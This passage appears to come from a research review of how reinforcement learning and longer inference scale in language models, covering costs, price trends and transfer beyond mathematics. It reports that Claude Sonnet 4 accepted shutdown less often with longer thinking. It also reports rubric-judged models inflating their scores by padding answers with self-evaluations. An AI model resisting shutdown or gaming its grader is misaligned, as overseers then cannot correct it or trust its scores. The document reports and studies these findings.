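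The curves therefore reflect better base models and answers up to sixteen times as long, as well as more RL, so their slope does not show what another tenfold increase in RL would add. They are more informative about the cycle that optimists hoped for in 2024, in which one model's correct solutions help train the next. Microsoft's team used this method to carry its gains from one base model to another, then improved on them further. The team says it used no solutions from other companies' models, so it was not catching up by learning from a stronger model.

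### Games, where some laws break down

Researchers used RL to train game-playing programs long before they applied it to language models, and games still allow much longer extrapolations. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small neural networks from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted scaling laws to the best results at budgets between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, then tested the forecasts with ten and a hundred times more compute.

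Average game scores were hard to predict because the points a game awards don't track a player's progress evenly. The researchers instead used Elo ratings, as in chess. Each trained program played the same 1,024 levels, and for every pair of programs the researchers counted how often one scored higher than the other. The resulting ratings rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute.

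| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

An error of 80 points is fairly small, especially for a hundredfold extrapolation. A program with the predicted rating would beat the real one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the forecast had been exact. Both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high, possibly because the curves had begun to flatten. The researchers may also have missed the best settings, since at that budget they trained only the model size that their law recommended.

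Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a practical drawback of the ratings, which is that they predict which of two programs would do better but not what either can do. As with pre-training loss, the most predictable measure may not be the one people want to know about.

Craftax also produced a reversal. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the cause was the order in which the programs learned to earn rewards. They first learned to fight enemies, which is easy. Then they learned that entering a dungeon earned more and didn't require fighting, so they stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another doesn't require a larger network, and a smaller one can play through more of the game for the same compute. Someone who had fitted a scaling law to that part of the range would have concluded that larger networks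 weren't worth using.

The explanation is a conjecture, though the record of the programs' achievements in the game supports it. The researchers argue from this case that there is no reason to expect a scaling law in every RL environment. Whether a law exists depends on the task, its rewards and the learning algorithm. School mathematics with a reward for the right answer seems to be a favourable case for language models. Long software or office tasks, with several rewards that a model can earn in different ways, could be less favourable, and the evidence from mathematics can't rule that out.

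### From one run to the next model

In these experiments, the successful forecasts for language models reached only two or three times beyond the data they were based on. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as Josh You inferred for the step from o1 to o3, it doubles in about five weeks. Even at fourfold growth a year, it doubles in six months. With a forecast that is reliable for one doubling, a company can predict how its current run will end but can learn little about the model it will release a year later.

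The larger difficulty is that the forecasts held the model and training method constant, while a new generation usually has a different base model, new training problems, longer answers and an improved algorithm. In the ScaleRL experiments, changes of this kind moved the ceiling. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute and was heading for a much higher pass rate. A sigmoid fitted to the smaller model would not have predicted this. Similarly, a perfect fit to o1's training would have predicted only the effect of continuing that training.

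This limits the pessimistic and optimistic arguments equally. The next recipe may have a higher ceiling even if the curve for the current one levels off, and a curve that is still rising in a straight line may begin to flatten with the next tenfold increase.

In pre-training, developers handle this problem by testing each change on a series of increasingly large models. Microsoft AI used such a series because improvements that look good in small models often shrink as compute grows. Meta applies a similar idea to whole generations of models. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", on which each generation validates the last before Meta trains larger models. This is a sensible way to manage uncertainty, and it implies that Meta expects to learn something at each step that it could not have calculated from the previous one.

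A developer that fits curves to its own runs can still learn a good deal before the public does. It can estimate the final score of a half-trained model and compare two recipes without training both to the end. This gives some support to Epoch AI's decision to give weight to the confidence of OpenAI's researchers in December 2024, but only for the next model or two. To predict the gains of later models, the researchers would have needed to know the ceilings of recipes that nobody had yet tried.

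## Whether longer thinking pays predictably, and what it costs

After training, a company or its customers can raise a model's scores by using more inference compute. The gain from each tenfold increase depends on how they use the compute.

A model can use extra computation at inference to write a longer chain of thought, to make many separate attempts and have a vote or a checker choose among them, or to work with tools by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

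### Many attempts

Two studies measured the returns in the summer of 2024, before o1 appeared. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had ordinary language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and counted the problems solved at least once, a measure called pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

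They found that the share of problems solved, c, often follows

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants, both negative here. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench results passes through 32% at 10 attempts, 50% at 100 and 65% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds 15 to 17 points, so the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis, much like OpenAI's inference chart for o1. Writing for Forethought, Ord concluded that such a chart can't show whether a model is reasoning well or only trying again and again. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, mainly because OpenAI had taken so long to develop it.

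The formula is less exact than the laws for pre-training, and some models' results did not fit it. Eight small models called Pythia solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

Repeated attempts also help much less without a reliable way to identify the correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods missed the correct answer on more than half of the problems the model had solved.

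When software tests can check the answers, several attempts by a weaker model can solve more bugs for less money than one attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared ways to use the same amount of test-time compute. They trained a Google model to revise its own answers one after another, and a second model to score individual steps so that a search could drop weak lines of reasoning. They sorted the MATH problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Revision tends to suit easier problems, where the first attempt is usually close. Harder ones may need separate attempts or a search, because the first approach is often wrong.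 By choosing the best method for each level, the researchers needed only about a quarter of the compute to match the results of the usual practice of picking the best of many attempts.

The researchers acknowledged that this saving does not count the compute used to estimate difficulty. They also found very little benefit on the hardest problems, where more pre-training worked better.

### Effort settings and work with tools

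Reasoning models made longer chains of thought the usual way to use inference compute. Customers often control their length through an effort setting or a thinking budget, but these settings can be a poor guide to how much the model thinks. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compares budgets of 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per request for Claude Opus 5. When the model wrote its first program for a robot, it used a median of 18,600 thinking tokens with the small budget and 17,800 with the large one. A chart of scores against settings may therefore show nothing about the gains from longer thinking.

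*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking made up a median of 94.7% of inference cost across runs with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.5 on the science test GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% at the high effort setting to 85.5% at the next setting up, which implies that total cost rose by about 60% if other costs stayed the same. The paper concludes that higher effort often brings only small gains in accuracy.

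The costs are different when a model works with tools, because it has to reread the growing record of its work at every step. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), this reread text made up 94% of tokens at the maximum effort setting. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, so it accounted for only 38% of the cost. The model's output made up 2.5% of the tokens but half the cost.

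More effort made little difference on four of the five tasks, because the model solved them nearly every time anyway. The clearest exception was a bug fix. Given only the original bug report, the model succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Across ten structured descriptions of the same bug, its success rate averaged 99.6%. A clearer request seems able to improve results as much as longer thinking does, and it costs less.

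### The price of o3's record

o3's ARC-AGI-1 results of December 2024 are the best-known example of an expensive gain. The high setting used about 170 times as much compute as the low one. According to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task at the high setting. If cost rose in line with compute, the low setting cost about $18.

| o3 setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 100 tasks |
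|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 75.7% | about $18 | about $1,800 |
| High compute | 87.5% | about $3,000 | about $300,000 |

On 100 puzzles, the high setting solves about 12 more than the low setting and costs about $298,000 more, or about $25,000 for each additional puzzle. Ord noted that an untrained person will solve one for about $3.

The gain is about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 30 on o1's inference chart. Gains shrink near 100%, but that explains only part of the difference. In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), the rise from 75.7% to 87.5% is less than a third of the rise from 20% to 80%. Yet it took a larger increase in compute than o1 needed to go from 20% to 80% on the AIME. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it shows that a slope from one benchmark can greatly overstate the gains on another.

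Ord also objected to treating the jump from o1's 32% to o3's 88% as three months of progress. Nobody had tested the two at the same cost, since even o3's low setting used over ten times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark. He estimated that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction, from $3,000 to $3, would take five years, so o3's 2024 performance would become affordable in about 2030.

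His objection to the comparison is sound, but the five-year figure is less well supported because later estimates of the price drop are larger, especially for the most demanding results.

Ord suggested that comparing whole curves is a better way to judge progress. If a new model only reaches each score at a third of the old cost, its curve moves to the left and keeps its shape. A higher ceiling or a steeper slope would be more impressive. In game-playing programs, for example, alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the choice. This halves the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead, which doubles the slope on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis.

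### When more thinking makes answers worse

Longer thinking can also lower a model's score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to test when this happens. One type of question mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought for longer. When the distraction was program code instead, accuracy fell to about 80%. The models' written reasoning often included the simple answer as a possibility, then returned to the distraction.

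OpenAI's o3 was more stable on the first version and improved with longer thinking on the second. But it did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox. Adding distractions to those questions improved its performance, probably by making the puzzle harder to recognise.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With no extended thinking, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, which was the best predictor. With more thinking, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model a few examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

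In some runs, Gema and colleagues asked models for a particular amount of thinking. In others, they drew five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced some of the largest drops in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions, but showed no such drop when the researchers set the thinking budget. A model that has already gone wrong may write more as a result, so comparing short and long answers can't show that length caused the errors. Drops under a set budget, such as those of Opus 4, are better evidence that longer thinking causes errors.

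Longer thinking also changed some answers about safety. When asked whether it would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 said it would 60% of the time with little thinking and 47% of the time with a lot. For o3, the rate rose from 72% to 76%. Results on most other safety tests were flat or noisy.

The researchers went looking for these exceptions. The same paper reports that accuracy stayed high with longer thinking on standard arithmetic tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a more ordinary limit, that extra thinking brings flat or negative returns on questions that depend mainly on knowing facts. This is unsurprising, since a model usually can't work out a missing fact by thinking for longer. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics partly because they expected inference compute to help most when a model already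 has the knowledge it needs.

Training can fix at least part of the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer, and ordinary RL left the results erratic. When the researchers rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length up to a peak. With a penalty for overthinking, the model did best at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

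More recent models still do a lot of thinking on tasks where it doesn't help. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports a document retrieval test in which researchers switched off reasoning in six models. Four did as well or better while generating 54–96% fewer tokens, and two Qwen models did worse. This problem is milder than the one Gema and colleagues found, and the result doesn't show whether 2026 models would still fail the fruit question. Anyone repeating their experiment would have to measure how much the models think, because a higher budget may not produce more thinking.

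### Costs that don't spread over users

Ord's economic objection applies even where longer thinking works well. Training is paid for once, so its cost per answer falls as the model is used more, but thinking must be paid for with every answer. If training costs $100 million, it adds 10 cents to each answer when the model gives a billion answers and 1 cent when it gives ten billion. If each answer also needs 5 cents' worth of thinking, that amount is the same in both cases.

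The comparison that Snell and colleagues made between a small model and one 14 times larger shows how much this matters. Suppose both train on X tokens, and the larger one then writes Y tokens for its users. With 6 FLOP per parameter per token in training and 2 in use, the small model can write m times as many tokens for the same total compute, where

m = 14 + 39 × X / Y

If users need a tenth as many tokens as training used, the small model can use about 400 times as many tokens on each answer. If they need ten times as many as training used, that figure falls to 18. Heavy use therefore favours the larger model. In the experiments, extra thinking was still the better choice for easy questions under heavy use, but the larger model did better on hard ones.

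### How fast an old result gets cheaper

Epoch AI argues that the burden of paying for longer thinking at every use is temporary, and compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath as evidence. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting needed about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the total cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token.

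A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold over a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year for the general trend. At the upper end, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Several improvements contribute to the fall in price. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), and they train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and cheaper chips reduce the cost of each token. Epoch AI warns that the decline could slow, since models below some size may be too small for general work. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the price of real work may have fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

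Gundlach and colleagues measured the trend more systematically by combining past prices with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so their figures include the cost of longer answers. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond or the AIME fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Across all models, the yearly factor was a little more than half as large. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the rate for the highest range applies to o3's puzzle results, Ord's thousandfold reduction would take about two years instead of five.

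To estimate the contribution of better methods, the researchers looked only at models that anyone can run, whose prices include less profit, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left an improvement of about 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this estimate a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. His index tracks the list price per token at a fixed level of capability, averaged across the market rather than taken from the cheapest suitable model. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The whole decline came in 2025, as new, more capable models appeared at prices close to those of older ones.

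By contrast, the more recent *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Old price divided by, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A given capability, very roughly | Recent trend | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score, with the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
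| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completing a task | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu | A token at a given capability, averaged over the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Averaging explains part of the gap, but not all of it. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a capability threshold, the price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. That is still less than a fivefold fall, which is 80%. An index of token prices also leaves out any saving from shorter answers, and the saving on FrontierMath came entirely from using fewer tokens.

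Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks and could not establish any decline. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because he had only one token count for each model, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered just 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch AI's estimate of the lowest costs depends. The estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 or more a year are more relevant to someone who wants a particular result as cheaply as possible. But the benchmarks may overstate how capable cheap models are, and Zhu's index was flat in 2026, which is a reason not to assume that prices will keep falling at the same rate.

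### The rising price of a new record

While old results got cheaper, new records got more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on the benchmarks they used rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and generated more text. At the rates they measured, a record score that costs $1,000 to achieve would cost $100 to $200 a year later, while the new record would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

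The dispute over Ord's argument is partly about whether the price that matters is that of a fixed task or that of the best available answers. Epoch AI is right that the cost of a fixed task will probably fall, so a company that needs one done can wait. But a customer who always wants the best available answers will pay more over time, as Ord feared, unless the newest models stop needing more computation per task.

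Higher spending also makes progress look faster than it is for people with a fixed budget. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved at about half the usual rate. The effect was much smaller on AIME and the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and they suggest that RL improved those scores without directly adding to inference costs. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's finding that longer answers supplied 92% of Claude's gain on a mathematics test similar to AIME. But Ord compared two models by the number of tokens they used, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of many models in dollars over time, when a falling price per token could have hidden much of the cost of longer answers.

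## Whether the gains reach tasks without checkable answers

The published scaling curves for RL and longer thinking come mostly from mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer in seconds. They can predict general progress only if the gains carry over to other work, such as writing, planning or giving advice.

### A comparison across benchmarks

Ho and Berg examined this in their August 2025 article for Epoch AI, which also estimated compute-equivalent gains. They compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, and most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. The gains were much larger in areas like mathematics and programming.

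Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing, a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suggested that fiction is hard to grade and therefore hard to train on, while locating a photograph depends partly on how well a model handles images. But they also found that reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another visual test. On AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. Ease of checking seems to matter in general, but it doesn't reliably predict how much reasoning models will improve on a particular benchmark.

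The 10% figure probably understates the share of tasks with no gain. Benchmarks tend to have short, definite answers because those are easy to score, and Ho and Berg warned that reasoning models do best on such tasks. The comparison is good evidence that the gains extend well beyond competition mathematics, but much weaker evidence about work that benchmarks don't cover.

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI says that for RL to work well, the pre-training data must contain much of what the task requires, and checking a solution must take few resources. A robot arm may take several minutes to attempt a task once, so it receives few rewards per day of training. He did not think every answer needed a formal proof, since people can often recognise a strong argument in philosophy. He found it plausible that reasoning models would greatly improve legal writing and financial modelling, but expected reliable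 computer-control agents to arrive significantly later.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

If training on mathematics also improved everything else, a company could avoid the problem of checking answers to other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. Models trained by RL transferred more than models trained to imitate written solutions.

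To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and the other learned by RL with a reward for correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four benchmarks.

| Type of test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
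| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other language tasks | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for RL in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

Imitation badly damaged the model's performance on ordinary language tasks, while RL improved it. But about two thirds of RL's gain on other reasoning tasks came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. When Cheng and colleagues tested the same base model on ACPBench a year later, it scored 54.3% before any RL. The two groups must have run or graded the test differently, and much of the apparent transfer may have been the model learning to format its answers as expected.

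*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that better formatting accounted for most of a small model's improvement from a short RL run. But another 2,000 steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient grading.

Cheng and colleagues trained the same Qwen base model on mathematics problems from Huan's set and gave identical training data to Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 benchmarks, including these four:

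| Benchmark | Qwen before and after | Gemma before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |

Both models got worse at following instructions and spotting false statements, and they scored worse on two safety tests. Huan and colleagues had found that Qwen improved slightly at the first two, so training the same base model on similar data can have different side effects.

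One weakness of the comparison between Qwen and Gemma is that Gemma had much less improvement to carry over to other tasks. It had already been through instruction training, and RL raised its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by only 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen.

The failures can be mundane. One ToolUse prompt was a request for five facts about axolotls. The base model made one correct request to the right tool. After RL, the model made the same request, then generated a fictitious further exchange with the tool and repeated the request, and the grader marked the answer wrong. A little extra training might remove this behavior, but a developer would have to notice it first, and it did not show up in the mathematics scores.

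Adding programming problems to Qwen's training raised its CodeContests score further, to 30.2%, and its AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%. Its scores on tool use and instruction following fell slightly further. Training on a wider range of problems can therefore help a lot, even in the original subject, without improving performance on every kind of task.

### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

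How far the gains from RL extend may depend on whether RL teaches a model new ways of reasoning or makes it use its existing ones more often. If RL only makes existing ones more frequent, it can't teach a model to solve problems that its base model never gets right.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in programming and visual problems as well as mathematics. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

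An imaginary benchmark with two problems shows how RL can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256. The base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solves the second problem at least once in 256 attempts and the RL-trained model never does.

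Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' results, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. On 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to the solutions its RL version wrote. They concluded that RL had made existing reasoning more frequent and that the RL model's abilities remained bounded by the base model's. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

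Even if the base model limits what RL can achieve, RL could still make models much more reliable before reaching that limit. For all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A better base model would also raise the limit.

Other researchers argued that RL needed longer training and harder problems. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) showed that prolonged RL could extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles with two-dimensional figures made of letters. *RL Grokking Recipe* also reports that a small Qwen model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

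*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the models from the prolonged training. The researchers noted that many base models solve nearly every problem on popular mathematics tests when given 1,024 attempts, so these tests cannot detect new abilities. They therefore collected high-school competition-style problems that small open models had failed in 1,024 attempts.

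| How the model was trained | Problems its base model had failed | Share it solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged RL, first version | 115 | 7.8% |
| Prolonged RL, second version | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, RL that encouraged exploration | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The second version's longer training raised the count from nine problems to 11. Some of these gains may be due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024, so the base model would probably solve a few of the problems it failed if given another 1,024 attempts. However, the base model for the prolonged training had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so RL may have had less to add.

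These results conflict less than they appear to, because the groups tested tasks of different difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) showed this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with up to 20 operations. RL on problems that were far too hard was much less effective. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

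Similarly, RL failed to carry the skill over to a new setting when examples of that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems. The exact threshold may not apply to large models, but the result suggests that RL needs some relevant knowledge to build on, as Barnett expected.

Cheng and colleagues found that after mathematics RL, Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a puzzle about planning how to move coloured boxes to their targets, rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. But on three mathematics benchmarks, the success rate with 1,024 attempts fell on two for Qwen and on all three for the other model family. Qwen's rate rose only on the 2025 AIME, from 76.7% to 83.3%.

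Most of the AIME changes depend on a few answers. Qwen's pass@1024 on the 2024 AIME fell from 27 problems to 25 because, after RL, the model no longer solved two of the problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one three times and the other once. The drop is too small to be statistically significant. The BoxNet gain of 17 problems out of 100 is stronger evidence.

The researchers classified the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions to see how its reasoning had changed, taking 16 answers to each question from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may already have had those strategies, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng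 and colleagues argue that RL could produce both the gains and the losses by changing how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies.

Whether a strategy is new or was previously too rare to be useful matters little for forecasting. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to solving it half the time, its users have gained an ability. But a developer has to find the rare success before RL can reinforce it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes one solution, in which a teacher guides the model on problems near or beyond its limit and RL then consolidates what it has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved in three model families, though the new reasoning came from the teacher. On tasks without checkable answers, the base model may already produce good attempts, but the training program can't identify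 them.

### Grading work that a program can't check

A proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof written in its own formal language, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader to check it. Ho and Berg reported that OpenAI's work on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used general methods for training models on tasks that are hard to verify, and they took this as a sign that reasoning gains could spread. Long professional tasks often pose a further problem, because each attempt takes a long time and receives only one uncertain judgement at the end.

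A common approach for writing and other open-ended work is to replace the single check with a rubric, a list of separate criteria that another language model judges. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies it to feedback on essays. The judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and each criterion has a weight, w. In its usual normalised form, the reward is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

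A rubric for feedback on an essay might give 5 points for identifying the main weakness, 3 for quoting an example and 2 for suggesting a revision. Feedback that identifies the weakness and suggests a revision, but quotes no example, would earn 7 out of 10. RL can then use that score as the reward, much as it uses the correctness of an answer in mathematics.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes some systems that use written principles to compare pieces of creative writing and others that generate new criteria for each long writing task. It also reports a study in which combining checkable problems with rubric-graded questions worked better than using either alone.

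The measured gains can be modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts, each with several instructions and about seven expert-written criteria. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. On a separate test of instruction following, scores for eight of nine instruction types held steady or rose by at most 4.5 points. This is some evidence of transfer, but the experiment was too small to show how the gains grow with RL compute.

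A rubric score can also rise without the work getting better, because the model learns what its judge rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misled the judge by adding lengthy evaluations of their own answers. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a set of responses had an average rubric score of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions not to reward mere claims of correctness. A stricter judge might also mark down some honest answers, so cheating may not explain the whole difference, but the difference is large enough to make the original score a poor measure of quality.

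High scores also weaken the training signal. In the same study, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts at one stage of training, so the model could learn nothing more about quality from those prompts.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a better way to tell improvement from exploitation. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the model's answers to unfamiliar tasks. If the training judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so the warning sign is a gap that widens during training. The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the paper does not treat its scores as the truth. Without this comparison, though, a smooth curve of rubric scores against RL compute could look just like the curves from mathematics even if the writing stayed the same.

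## What shorter gaps between releases say about the pace of progress

Shorter gaps between releases do not by themselves show that research has sped up. The length of a gap depends on which events one counts, and companies can shorten it without doing research any faster. Release dates still seem useful as a measure of progress because they require no benchmark or grader. If a company used to release a better model every year or two and now does so every three months, its research appears to have sped up, whatever the models are good at. Noam Brown's remark that OpenAI had announced o1 just three months before o3 was persuasive for this reason.

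### How long it took to get from o1 to o3

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, published the full o1 on 5 December and opened it to developers on 17 December. It announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The estimated growth rate depends heavily on which dates are used. The last column below shows the yearly growth that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 would imply over each interval.

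| Start | End | Days | Implied growth in RL compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | o3 announced | 99 | about 4,900-fold |
| o1 opened to developers | o3 released | 120 | about 1,100-fold |
| o1-preview released | o3 released | 216 | about 49-fold |

Brown counted the 99 days. Epoch AI counted the 120 days, or four months, when it forecast that RL would soon catch up with total training compute. With growth of 49-fold a year, the catch-up from its estimate for R1 would take about two years instead of 11 months. (o1-preview may have had less RL than the final o1, in which case the increase over the 99 and 216 days was more than tenfold.)

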